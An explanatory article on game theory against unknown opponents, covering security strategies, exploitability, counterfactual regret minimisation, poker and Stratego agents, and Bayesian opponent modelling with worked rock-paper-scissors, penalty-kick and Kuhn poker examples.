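# Acting against opponents whose strategies are unknown: opponent modelling, robust equilibria and worst-case guarantees

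## The problem of an unknown opponent

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other decision-makers do. Much of it assumes that the players know a good deal about one another, but often they don't. A poker player facing strangers, a goalkeeper facing an unfamiliar penalty taker and a program bargaining with another company's program all know the rules and little else. An agent (a person, program or robot) in this position can guess how the others will play and try to profit from the guess. It can also choose a strategy that limits the damage whatever they do. These two aims conflict, and most research on unknown opponents concerns how much of one to give up for the other.

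### Games, strategies and equilibrium

A game consists of a set of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that player. A strategy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. It is mixed if it leaves any choice to chance, and pure otherwise. Rock-paper-scissors has only one situation, so a strategy is three probabilities that add up to one. Even Leduc Hold'em, a six-card version of poker that researchers use for testing, has 936 situations that its players can tell apart, and each needs its own set of probabilities.

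A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against the other players' given strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may choose among their pure strategies at random. His proof uses a rule that shifts each player's probabilities toward pure strategies that would have given a higher payoff. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some combination of strategies unchanged. No player can improve on their own strategy at that combination, so it is an equilibrium.

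In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in two-handed poker without a house fee. In a general-sum game, the players' interests may partly conflict and partly coincide. For example, a buyer and a seller disagree about the price, but both may lose if no sale takes place.

The security value is the highest expected payoff a player can guarantee whatever the others do. If $u(x,y)$ is the player's expected payoff from strategy $x$ when the others play $y$, the security value is

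$$v = \max_x \min_y u(x,y).$$

The formula works from the inside out. For each strategy $x$, find the play by the others that hurts most, then choose the $x$ whose worst result is least bad. That choice is a security strategy. In two-player zero-sum games the most that one player can guarantee equals the least to which the other can hold that player, and this common number is the value of the game. It gives a yardstick for how vulnerable a strategy is. The exploitability of $x$ is how far its worst-case payoff falls below the value:

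$$\varepsilon(x) = v - \min_y u(x,y).$$

A strategy with zero exploitability is an equilibrium strategy.

### A biased player and two ways to reply

Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors pays 1, a loss costs 1 and a tie pays nothing. A player has come to believe that the person across the table plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. The average payoffs per round are these:

| Reply | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Against the believed mix | Worst case |
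|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Always paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paper is the best response to the belief. It wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 a round. If the opponent switches to scissors, paper loses 1 a round.

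Playing each move a third of the time earns 0 on average against any opponent, and no strategy guarantees more. Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$ earns an average of $p-s$ against rock, $s-r$ against paper and $r-p$ against scissors. These three numbers add to zero, so the smallest cannot be positive, and it equals zero only when the probabilities are equal. The value of the game is therefore 0. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1. The biased player's strategy has an exploitability of 0.25, the average amount that always playing paper wins against it.

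If the only alternative to the believed mix is an opponent who always throws scissors, paper does better on average than the even mix only when the belief has more than an 80% chance of being right. The subject concerns the range of choices between these two replies. Mixing them in different proportions gives intermediate trade-offs between profiting from a correct belief and limiting losses from a wrong one.

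In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move equally often wins nothing on average, even against an opponent who always throws rock. Equilibrium strategies in poker do profit from some mistakes, though sometimes by very little. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a neural network to play Leduc Hold'em, moving from equilibrium play toward a best response based on the opponent's betting. They tested it on twelve opponents, which they made by distorting the equilibrium strategy in various directions. The most reckless opponent raised far too often and had an exploitability of 1.26 big blinds a hand (the big blind is a standard unit of stakes). Equilibrium play won 0.018 big blinds a hand against it, while the network won 0.839.

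Across all twelve opponents, the network earned an average of 0.106 a hand more than equilibrium play would have, but that one opponent accounts for most of the gain; the average over the other eleven is about 0.04. Against four of the milder opponents, the network did worse than equilibrium play, by as much as 0.171 a hand. The test was also fairly easy, because the same method of distortion had produced both these opponents and the players the network trained on. A correct model of a bad player can therefore earn a lot, but a wrong or unnecessary adjustment loses some money.

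### What an agent may not know

An agent may not know an opponent's strategy or goals, how rational the opponent is, or whether it is adapting. These kinds of uncertainty call for different remedies.

In the simplest case, only the opponent's strategy is unknown. The rock-paper-scissors player knows what the opponent wants, but not the probability of each move. Observing the opponent helps the player estimate these probabilities, but only slowly. For example, ten rocks in twenty rounds is weak evidence that the opponent favours rock, because a player who chose each move with equal probability would still throw ten or more rocks in about one in eleven runs of that length.

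Goals are harder to observe than moves. Someone playing rock-paper-scissors with a small child may be trying to lose. Nashed and Zilberstein (2022), in *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains*, use robot soccer as their standard example. Scoring is clearly valuable, but experts disagree on how to value the moves leading up to it, and a team does not know how its opponents value them. Uncertainty about goals also makes the actions an agent observes harder to interpret. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, point out that the same action can indicate quite different intentions depending on whether the two sides share a goal.

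Even an opponent with known goals may pursue them badly. In experiments cited by Nashed and Zilberstein, people playing rock-paper-scissors fell into patterns that a good enough observer could exploit, but their human opponents failed to spot them. Such a pattern is weak evidence of irrationality, though. A rational player who expects the other side to mix evenly sees all three moves as equally good, and so expects to lose nothing by throwing rock half the time. The bias in the running example could come from a player who blunders or from a rational player with a mistaken belief.

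A model that would improve with every round against a fixed opponent can go out of date against one that learns, because the opponent responds to how the agent uses it. In rock-paper-scissors, an attentive opponent will eventually answer repeated paper with scissors. According to Albrecht and Stone, early modelling methods mostly assumed fixed behaviour because tracking changes added complexity; later methods allow for more change. Adaptation also makes it unclear when to act on a discovered weakness. Nashed and Zilberstein observe that exploiting it immediately may not be the best long-run reply, since this shows the opponent what the agent has learned. An opponent can also play extra rocks on purpose, to draw the agent into playing paper before the stakes rise.

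A security strategy avoids all four problems. The agent doesn't have to predict the opponent's moves or take a view on how the opponent reasons. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, stress that a player needs to know only its own payoffs to compute a security strategy. The drawback is that the strategy doesn't use anything the agent does know about the opponent.

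### What an equilibrium predicts and what it protects

The assumption that an unknown opponent will play its part in an equilibrium needs a good deal of support. One standard justification requires the players to be rational, to know that the others are rational, and to know one another's beliefs, but a player facing a stranger lacks this knowledge.

*Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) uses weaker assumptions, placing two conditions on the actions a player could plausibly take. All of a player's plausible actions must be best responses to the same belief about the opponent, and plausible actions must stay plausible when implausible ones are removed from the game. For almost all two-player zero-sum games, these conditions single out exactly the actions that equilibrium strategies use with positive probability. They don't determine how often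 a player takes each action, which is what someone facing an unknown opponent wants to know. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium uses all three moves, so the result rules out none of them and is consistent with an opponent who throws rock half the time.

Games with several equilibria add another difficulty, because rational players may aim for different ones. One of Nash's small examples has two equilibria in pure strategies, with each player preferring a different one, and a third in mixed strategies. He remarked that in empirical tests people tended toward one of the two pure equilibria, but an observer could not have predicted which one from the definition of equilibrium alone.

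Equilibrium does much better as protection, provided the game has two players and is zero-sum. Suppose the first player earns $v$ in some equilibrium. The second player's strategy is a best response, so no other strategy would earn the second player more. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, no reply to the first player's equilibrium strategy can push the first player's payoff below $v$. The players also don't need to have the same equilibrium in mind, because in these games any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other.

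Both properties can fail once interests overlap. In another of Nash's examples, two players each choose between two actions. Each gets 1 if their choices match and loses 10 if they don't. Matching on either action is an equilibrium. If the players follow different equilibria, both lose 10, although each could have limited its expected loss to 4.5 by tossing a coin. Hargreaves Heap and Seven make the general point that strategies taken from different equilibria can leave both players below their security values.

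Playing an equilibrium strategy can be risky even when the game has only one equilibrium. Suppose a firm can make a part itself and earn 1 for certain, or order it from a supplier and earn 3 if the supplier delivers and 0 if it doesn't. If the supplier always earns more by delivering, the only equilibrium is for the firm to order and the supplier to deliver. But if the supplier fails to deliver, through carelessness or for some private reason, the firm earns 0 instead of the 1 it could have guaranteed itself. The supplier's best response maximises the supplier's own payoff, so it doesn't guarantee the firm a minimum.

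This is why exploitability has a clear meaning only in a limited class of games. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that the traditional definition applies only to two-player zero-sum games. Even a zero-sum game loses the guarantee when it has three players, because one opponent can change strategy in a way that hurts the first player and benefits the third.

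The protection has critics even where it holds. Daniel Ellsberg's "reluctant duelist" objection, raised in 1956, is that a player facing a naive opponent has no obvious reason to keep mixing as equilibrium demands, and has to abandon equilibrium play to take advantage of the naivety. Brandl and Brandt treat the objection as still open.

### Two traditions

Worst-case play goes back to John von Neumann, who proved in 1928 that two-player zero-sum games have a value, as defined above. The French mathematician Émile Borel had begun studying such games earlier. *John von Neumann's conception of the minimax theorem* (2002) traces the idea from the 1928 proof, through a 1937 link to fixed-point theorems, to von Neumann's 1944 book with the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

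Opponent modelling means estimating how another agent will act from prior knowledge, observation or both. Albrecht and Stone trace some of its earliest work to George Brown's "fictitious play" of 1951, in which each player assumes that the other will choose each action as often as in the past. Fictitious play was originally a method for computing equilibria. Opponent modelling gained a separate purpose in computer chess, where programs chose moves by assuming a flawless adversary. From the 1980s, researchers saw that real players have limits, and that a program that used knowledge of those limits could do better than one that assumed perfect play.

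### The order of the work

A good first step in building an agent for unknown opponents is to compute the payoff it can guarantee, as a baseline for judging later risks. The next steps are to model the opponent from its play and choose a response that exploits the model while capping the loss if the model is wrong. In repeated play, the agent can also risk winnings it has already made, or it can do without a model and learn from results alone, keeping its regret (the shortfall against the best fixed strategy in hindsight) small.

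When interests only partly conflict, planning for the worst case may be too pessimistic. The builder has to decide which departures from expected behaviour a plan should withstand, and how an agent can cooperate with strangers without being exploited. For vehicles and robots, the builder must also consider physical safety. A finished agent then needs testing, ideally against opponents trained to beat it. Testing is even more important for agents built on language models, because they meet counterparts that nobody described to them in advance. One can then ask how much of the promised protection the evidence supports.

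## Computing what can be guaranteed

### Solving a small game

Von Neumann's 1928 result, the minimax theorem, covers every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies. With $u(x,y)$ again as the first player's expected payoff, it states that

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y).$$

On the left-hand side, the first player commits to a strategy and the opponent replies knowing it. On the right-hand side, the opponent commits first. In rock-paper-scissors with pure strategies, the player who replies always wins. The theorem shows that this advantage disappears once players can commit to probabilities instead of single moves.

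A penalty kick can be modelled as a game small enough to solve by hand. Suppose a goal is worth 1 to the kicker and −1 to the goalkeeper, and any other outcome is worth 0 to both. The invented figures below give the probability of a goal for a kicker who is better at shooting left, with left and right as the kicker sees them.

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick left | 0.5 | 0.9 |
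| Kick right | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Always kicking left guarantees 0.5, and always kicking right guarantees 0.2. If the kicker goes left with probability $p$, the chance of a goal is $0.8 - 0.3p$ when the keeper dives left and $0.2 + 0.7p$ when the keeper dives right. Raising $p$ lowers the first number and raises the second, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at $p = 0.6$. The kicker then scores with probability 0.62 whatever the keeper does. By the same calculation, a keeper who dives left 70% of the time holds the kicker to 0.62 wherever the ball goes, so the value of the game is 0.62. Kicking each way half the time guarantees only 0.55, which is 0.07 below the value, so its exploitability is 0.07. Playing each move equally often is safe in rock-paper-scissors only because that game is symmetric.

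With more actions, a computer can find the security strategy by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints. Let $a_{ij}$ be the player's payoff when it uses pure strategy $i$ and the opponent uses pure strategy $j$, and let $x_i$ be the probability of $i$. The program is

$$\text{maximise } v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i a_{ij} \ge v \ \text{ for every } j, \qquad \sum_i x_i = 1, \qquad x_i \ge 0.$$

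One constraint for each pure reply is enough, because a mixed reply gives an average of the pure results, which cannot be worse than the worst of them. Every linear program has a companion problem with the same optimal value. Here, solving the companion problem gives the opponent's security strategy, and the equality of the two values is the minimax theorem.

### Learning from regret

In poker, a player cannot see the whole position. An information set is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. A player who holds a queen and faces a bet is in the same information set whether the opponent has a king or a jack, and must choose each action with the same probability in both cases. A pure strategy fixes an action for every information set, so ten information sets with three actions each give 59,049 pure strategies. Rewriting the linear program in terms of sequences of actions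 makes it far smaller, but large poker games are still too big for standard solvers.

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, avoids this through repeated self-play using a rule called regret matching. After each round, a player works out how much more each action would have earned than the strategy it used, and adds this regret to a running total for the action. In the next round, it chooses each action with probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, it chooses all actions with equal probability.

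Suppose the kicker and the keeper both start by going each way half the time. Against this keeper, kicks to the left score 70% of the time, kicks to the right 50%, and the kicker's mix 60%. The kicker's regret is therefore +0.1 for left and −0.1 for right, so in round two the kicker always goes left. The keeper conceded more by diving left in round one, so in round two the keeper always dives right. This concedes a goal 90% of the time, so in round three the keeper dives left seven times in eight. Each strategy keeps changing in response to the other, but their averages over all rounds approach the equilibrium found above, in which the kicker goes left 60% of the time and the keeper 70%.

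A short argument explains why averaging works. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the average strategies, and suppose neither player's average regret per round is above $\varepsilon$. The first player's best fixed strategy would have earned $\max_x u(x,\bar y)$ a round. The opponent's best fixed strategy would have held the first player to $\min_y u(\bar x,y)$. The players' actual earnings cancel when the two regrets are added, which leaves

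$$\max_x u(x,\bar y) - \min_y u(\bar x,y) \le 2\varepsilon.$$

The value of the game lies between these two payoffs, so neither average strategy has an exploitability above $2\varepsilon$.

CFR applies regret matching separately at each information set. The difficulty is to value an action there without knowing the true position. For player $i$ at information set $I$, CFR computes a counterfactual value for each action $a$:

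$$v_i(I,a) = \sum_{h \in I} \pi_{-i}(h)\, u_i(h,a).$$

The sum runs over the positions $h$ in the information set. The weight $\pi_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that chance and the opponent would produce $h$ if player $i$ always chose the actions leading to it, and $u_i(h,a)$ is the player's expected payoff from taking $a$ at $h$ when play then follows the current strategies. Leaving out the player's own probability of reaching $I$ lets CFR keep improving play in situations the current strategy avoids.

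In each round $t$, CFR goes through the game tree and adds up regrets, with $\sigma^t(I,b)$ as the current probability of action $b$:

$$R^T(I,a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(v_i^t(I,a) - \sum_b \sigma^t(I,b)\,v_i^t(I,b)\Big).$$

Regret matching then sets the next probabilities:

$$\sigma^{T+1}(I,a) = \frac{\max(0, R^T(I,a))}{\sum_b \max(0, R^T(I,b))}.$$

At the end, CFR averages the strategies from all rounds, weighting each round's probabilities at $I$ by how likely the player's own actions were to reach $I$. Low regret at every information set implies low regret for the whole strategy. Total regret grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, according to *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025). Running a hundred times as many rounds therefore cuts the bound on exploitability by a factor of ten. In practice, convergence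 is often faster.

### Limit hold'em

The best-known success of this approach is in heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) reported in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that they had "essentially" solved it, the first time anyone had done this for a hidden-information game that people play competitively. They used CFR+, which resets negative regret totals to zero after every round. In the penalty game, round two leaves the kicker with a large negative total for kicking right. Under ordinary regret matching, the kicker doesn't try right again until round seven, but with resets the kicker tries it in round four.

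Tammelin, Burch and colleagues report in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* that the computation took 68 days on 4,800 processors and would have needed 262 tebibytes of storage without compression. The resulting program, Cepheus, has an exploitability below a thousandth of a big blind per game, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Course notes from Swarthmore College explain that this is close enough to zero because, after a lifetime of games, Cepheus would still have about a 5% chance of being ahead of an opponent who played the best response to it.

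### Measuring exploitability exactly

Such a figure requires an exact best response. With one player's strategy fixed, finding the best reply is an ordinary planning problem that a program can solve by working back from the end of the game. At each of the opponent's information sets, the program weights the possible positions by how likely chance and the fixed strategy are to produce them, then picks the action with the highest weighted payoff. Researchers usually do this for both seats and average the results. For scale, *BluffJAX* (2026) lists the exploitability of completely random play as 0.458 in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, and 2.374 in Leduc Hold'em.

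Until recently, few researchers could compute exact exploitability for games much larger than Leduc. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released software that computes it in about 30 to 90 seconds for five games, the largest with 27 million information sets. One is a version of liar's dice. The others are versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex, on 3×3 boards, in which players cannot see each other's moves. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, so an exploitability of 1 means that a perfect opponent wins every time.

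They used the software to compare plain policy-gradient methods, which train a neural network by making actions more likely when they turn out better than expected, with more elaborate alternatives. Across 7,000 training runs, none of the alternatives outperformed the policy-gradient methods, contrary to a common belief. Game theorists had reason to distrust policy-gradient methods in self-play, because a network that learns to beat its current self at rock-paper-scissors can cycle through the three moves forever. Many researchers had therefore built neural-network versions of CFR and fictitious play, or methods that train a growing pool of best responses. In one game, the pool-of-responses method ended with an exploitability of 1 in at least half of the configurations tried.

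A likely reason for the earlier bad reputation of the plain methods is that they need a stronger reward for staying random than researchers normally give them. The best average results came with a coefficient of 0.05 to 0.2 on this reward, while the defaults in popular software range from 0 to 0.01. Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of their five games are similar, that they tested one method from each rival family, and that all of the methods were still improving when training stopped.

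Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, went further with a policy-gradient method called VRPO. An equilibrium strategy keeps randomising, so the result of a sampled game depends partly on which later actions were sampled. VRPO averages over the possible later actions to get a less noisy estimate of the current action's value. The table compares VRPO with MAPPO, an earlier policy-gradient method, and with methods that store a separate set of probabilities for every information set. The figures for those last methods are from Rudolph and colleagues, after 512 rounds.

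| Method | Abrupt dark hex, 3×3 | Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 0.193 | 0.287 |
| CFR | 0.030 | 0.016 |
| CFR+ | 0.0012 | 0.0005 |
| Discounted CFR (gives old regrets less weight) | 0.0010 | 0.0004 |
| MAPPO | 0.125 | 0.117 |
| VRPO | 0.079 | 0.090 |

The two groups of figures come from different experiments, so only large differences between them mean much, but the best network is roughly a hundred times as exploitable as the best CFR variants. In the Hex game, which has no draws, an exploitability of 0.08 means that a perfect opponent who takes each seat half the time wins about 54% of games. VRPO's lead over other networks also shrank below the headline figure of "more than 15%" when Fan and Farina varied the strength of the push toward randomness and gave each method its best setting. Its lead over its closest rival was then about 9%, 14% and 3% in the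 three games they measured.

Other refinements are still lowering exploitability. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) reports that policy-gradient training reaches lower exploitability when it pulls the network toward an average of its own recent versions instead of toward uniformly random play. The timing of updates matters for the CFR family too. In a liar's dice test from *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (2026), exploitability after 10,000 rounds was about 0.00000005 when the players updated in turn, and eight times that when they updated simultaneously.

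When a program can search the whole game, CFR gives a much better guarantee than a neural network. Networks are useful for games too large to search, but nobody can compute exact exploitability in those games.

### When the game is too large to search

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of chips, and the two-player competition version has over $10^{160}$ decision points. For years, researchers could judge programs for it only by playing them against each other. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, devised a cheap test called local best response. The testing program can query the strategy under test for its action probabilities with any hand, and it uses them as follows:

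1. It starts by treating all private hands the opponent could hold as equally likely.
2. After each opponent action, it multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the strategy would take that action with that hand, then rescales the results to add up to one.
3. On its own turn, it works out its chance of winning if neither side bets again, along with the chance that the opponent folds to each possible raise.
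4. It takes the action with the highest expected winnings under these assumptions, or folds if none is positive.

The tester crudely assumes that betting will stop, but it still plays legal poker, so it cannot win more on average than a best response would. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability.

Lisý and Bowling ran the test on the second- and third-placed programs from the 2016 computer poker competition and on two older programs. They found that each could lose more than 3.18 big blinds a hand, while folding every hand loses only 0.75. The competition's top three had finished within 0.024 big blinds a hand of one another, and the competition ranking did not show which programs were safer. Slumbot beat Act1 head to head but lost 4.02 big blinds a hand in its worst test, compared with 3.30 for Act1. Most of the weakness came from grouping similar hands together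 to make the game small enough for CFR.

A lower bound can also be far below the true value. When the tester was free to raise from the first betting round, it won 0.76 big blinds a hand from Slumbot. When it only checked and called for two rounds before using the same raises, it won 3.76. Against another program, with a restricted set of bets, the tester lost 0.54 a hand, although a full best response with those bets would have won 0.09. A poor result for the tester therefore doesn't show that a strategy is safe.

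The same problem arises when researchers train a neural network to approximate the best response. *NashDreamer* (2026) used this approach for the card game Goofspiel and for Battleship. In two of ten runs of one experiment, the trained opponent did worse than the strategy it was supposed to improve on because its training budget was too small.

### Stratego and other recent agents

For the largest games, the main evidence is results against strong players. Stratego is a board game in which each side hides the identities of its 40 pieces, which can be arranged in more than $10^{33}$ ways. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepMind's DeepNash, which used self-play to aim for an approximate equilibrium. DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on a public website, but at the 2023 world championship it lost to most of the highest-ranked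 players who played it.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, did much better with a program called Ataraxos. It cost less than $8,000 to train, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness in one game and use it in the next. That makes the match a better test of exploitability than a series of games against different people. The result still doesn't establish a limit on how much a perfect opponent could win, and the poker programs of 2016 also looked strong until someone searched systematically for their weaknesses.

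An Ataraxos experiment shows how easily such a weakness can arise. Before each move, the program samples likely arrangements of the hidden pieces and plays out its options, using its own network for both sides. It then shifts its move probabilities toward the options that did best, with a penalty for moving too far from the network's original choice. With the penalty, its Elo rating (a standard measure of playing strength) was 2,218. The rating was 2,095 with no search and 1,733 with search but no penalty. Without the penalty, the search favoured moves that exploited quirks of the simulated opponent that real opponents didn't share.

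Plain policy-gradient training has also worked in a fast-moving strategy game. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Straka, Lisý and Schmid, describes an agent that trained for seven days on four graphics processors and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. In no-limit hold'em, VRPO won 0.033 big blinds a hand over a million hands against a 2022 version of Slumbot. The local best response test showed that the 2016 version could be exploited, so a narrow win over Slumbot is weak evidence about VRPO's worst case.

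### Three or more players

Suppose three people each choose heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, that person pays each of them 1. If all three match, nobody pays. The game is zero-sum, and it has an equilibrium where everyone chooses heads and another where everyone chooses tails, because in either case anyone who switched alone would lose 2. But if the first player chooses heads and the others choose tails, the first player loses 2, the worst result in the game, although all three used equilibrium strategies.

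The minimax theorem also fails here. Tossing a coin limits the first player's expected loss to 1, and no strategy guarantees a smaller loss, since the others might both choose whichever side the first player chooses less often. But if the others had to fix their probabilities first and choose independently, the first player would always have a reply that at least breaks even. The two sides of the theorem's equation are therefore −1 and 0. They are equal only if the other two players can coordinate using a coin toss that the first player cannot see, which in effect makes them a single opponent.

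Fan and Farina extend exploitability to any number of players by defining it as the average amount a player could gain if only that player changed strategy. When all three players choose heads, exploitability is zero, but a player who sticks to heads can still lose 2 if both others switch.

Pluribus, the program with which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019, has no worst-case guarantee. They trained it through self-play with a form of CFR, which has not been proven to reach an equilibrium with six players, and even an equilibrium strategy would not have provided such a guarantee. The evidence that Pluribus plays well is its winnings against those professionals, which don't show how it would do against opponents who worked together.

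### When interests overlap

In a general-sum game, a player can still compute its security value with the linear program above, but this value may be far less than the player could earn by coordinating with the other. Suppose two firms must each choose one of ten plug designs for products that are meant to work together. Each earns 10 if the designs match and nothing if they don't. A firm that chooses uniformly at random has a one-in-ten chance of matching, whatever the other does, so it can guarantee an expected payoff of 1, and no strategy guarantees more.

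The calculation gives such a low figure because it treats the other firm as an enemy. In fact, the other firm has no reason to avoid a match deliberately, since it would lose its own 10 as well. But trusting it to follow one's favourite equilibrium is also risky, so some researchers look for solutions between equilibrium and worst-case play.

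## Modelling the opponent from its play

An agent must use what it has seen of an opponent's play to exploit the opponent's weaknesses fully. Albrecht and Stone define an opponent model broadly, as a function that takes some of the observed history and predicts something about the opponent, such as its next action, its current goal or the kind of player it is. The simplest models count how often the opponent has taken each action.

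### Counting moves

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent can keep a tally of the opponent's moves. Small tallies are unreliable, so the agent starts with a few imaginary observations of each move. If the opponent has chosen action $a$ on $n_a$ occasions and $\alpha_a$ is the number of imaginary ones, the predicted probability is

$$P(a) = \frac{n_a + \alpha_a}{\sum_b (n_b + \alpha_b)}.$$

With two imaginary observations of each move, the model starts by giving each move a probability of one third. After ten rocks, five papers and five scissors, it gives rock a probability of 12/26, or 46%, and the other two moves 27% each. Against an opponent who never changes strategy, the real observations eventually far outnumber the imaginary ones, and the predictions approach the true probabilities. The rule is exact Bayesian updating for an agent whose starting belief is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard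 probability distribution over all mixed strategies. Fictitious play uses the same counting rule.

For a single round, the agent's remaining uncertainty about the opponent's exact strategy doesn't matter. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, prove that the expected payoff against a range of possible opponent strategies equals the payoff against their average. They also bound the effect of small errors. If no payoff exceeds $M$ in size, the opponent has $N$ actions and every predicted probability is within $\delta$ of the truth, then the agent's payoff is within $MN\delta$ of the forecast. In rock-paper-scissors, errors of up to two percentage points can change the payoff by at most 0.06 a round.

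Tallies can also miss a pattern completely. Suppose an opponent always plays the move that would have beaten the agent's last one. If the agent plays each move equally often, the opponent's totals will be even too. But keeping a separate tally for each possible previous move by the agent would predict the opponent's every move. The builder therefore has to know, or guess, which factors drive the opponent's decisions. Including many factors leaves few observations for each combination of them. A thousand hands of Leduc Hold'em, which has 936 situations, would supply only a few observations of each.

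### Choosing among opponent types

An agent with experience of other players can start from a list of types and work out which one it is facing. Suppose that half of all rock-paper-scissors players mix evenly and the other half throw rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. If a new opponent throws rock, Bayes' rule gives the probability that this is a biased player:

$$P(\text{biased} \mid \text{rock}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times \tfrac13} = 0.6.$$

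Each rock multiplies the odds that the player is biased by 1.5, and each other throw multiplies them by 0.75. Ten rocks in twenty rounds raise the probability of bias to 76%, and forty in eighty raise it to 99%. At 76%, the agent expects to win 0.19 a round by playing paper, compared with 0.25 if it knew the player was biased.

Types are most useful in large games, where an observation in one situation is evidence about all the others. A poker player who bluffs too much with one hand probably does so with other hands. But the list of types may leave out the actual opponent. In 2005, Finnegan Southey and colleagues proposed a practical method for poker called Bayesian best response. The agent draws a modest number of complete strategies at random from its prior, treats them as the possible types, and responds to their average, weighted by how probable each has become.

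Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, shows that this method can fail even against an opponent who never changes. He calls a method consistent if its model converges to such an opponent's true strategy. Suppose the opponent mixes evenly and the agent has drawn these three types:

| Type | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
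| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Weighting the three types equally gives exactly the opponent's strategy, but Bayes' rule shifts the weight toward the single type that best explains the data. One throw of each kind has probability 0.032 under type A, 0.018 under B and 0.030 under C. These differences compound, so after 300 evenly divided throws the agent is 99.8% sure that the opponent is type A. It then expects to profit by always throwing scissors, although no strategy profits against this opponent.

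### What folded cards hide

Simple counting is consistent when the agent sees everything relevant to each decision, but in poker it usually doesn't. In Kuhn poker, for example, each player antes a dollar and receives one card from a deck of a king, a queen and a jack, and there is at most one bet of a dollar. The players see each other's cards at the end of the hand unless one of them folds.

Suppose the agent bets with a queen 100 times against an opponent who always calls with a king and calls with a jack 20% of the time. In a typical run, the opponent holds the king 50 times and the jack 50 times, and with the jack it calls 10 times and folds 40. The agent sees the jack only when the opponent calls. If it counts only the cards it sees, it will conclude that the opponent always calls with a jack.

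In this case, the agent can correct the bias. It knows that kings and jacks are equally likely, and it has already seen about as many kings as it should expect, so nearly all the folds must have come from jacks. Ganzfried's method applies this kind of reasoning to the whole game. Let $y_i$ be the probability that the opponent's own choices produce action sequence $i$. For each hand $t$, let $O_t$ be the set of sequences consistent with what the agent saw, and let $q_j$ be weights based on how likely the deal was to produce the cards in question. The method then solves

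$$\max_y \; \sum_i (\alpha_i - 1)\log y_i + \sum_t \log\Big(\sum_{j \in O_t} q_j y_j\Big),$$

subject to the opponent's probabilities adding up correctly in every situation. The first sum represents the prior. The second measures how well the strategy explains the hands, with a fold counting partly toward each card that could have produced it. If every $\alpha_i$ is at least 1, the function has no false peaks, so a program can climb steadily to the most probable strategy.

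Ganzfried tested the method on 100 randomly generated Kuhn poker opponents, playing 3,000 hands against each. The older methods used ten sampled types.

| Method | Average profit per hand at the end ($) |
|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 0.576 |
| Ganzfried's method | 0.573 |
| Bayesian best response | 0.557 |
| Respond to one type, drawn by probability | 0.547 |
| Respond to the most probable type | 0.537 |
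| Best equilibrium strategy for each opponent | 0.173 |

Inconsistency did little harm here, since Bayesian best response still earned 97% of the maximum. Ganzfried didn't test a larger game, which ten samples would cover much less well. The advantage over equilibrium play was big largely because the opponents used random strategies, which made them much worse than a typical human player.

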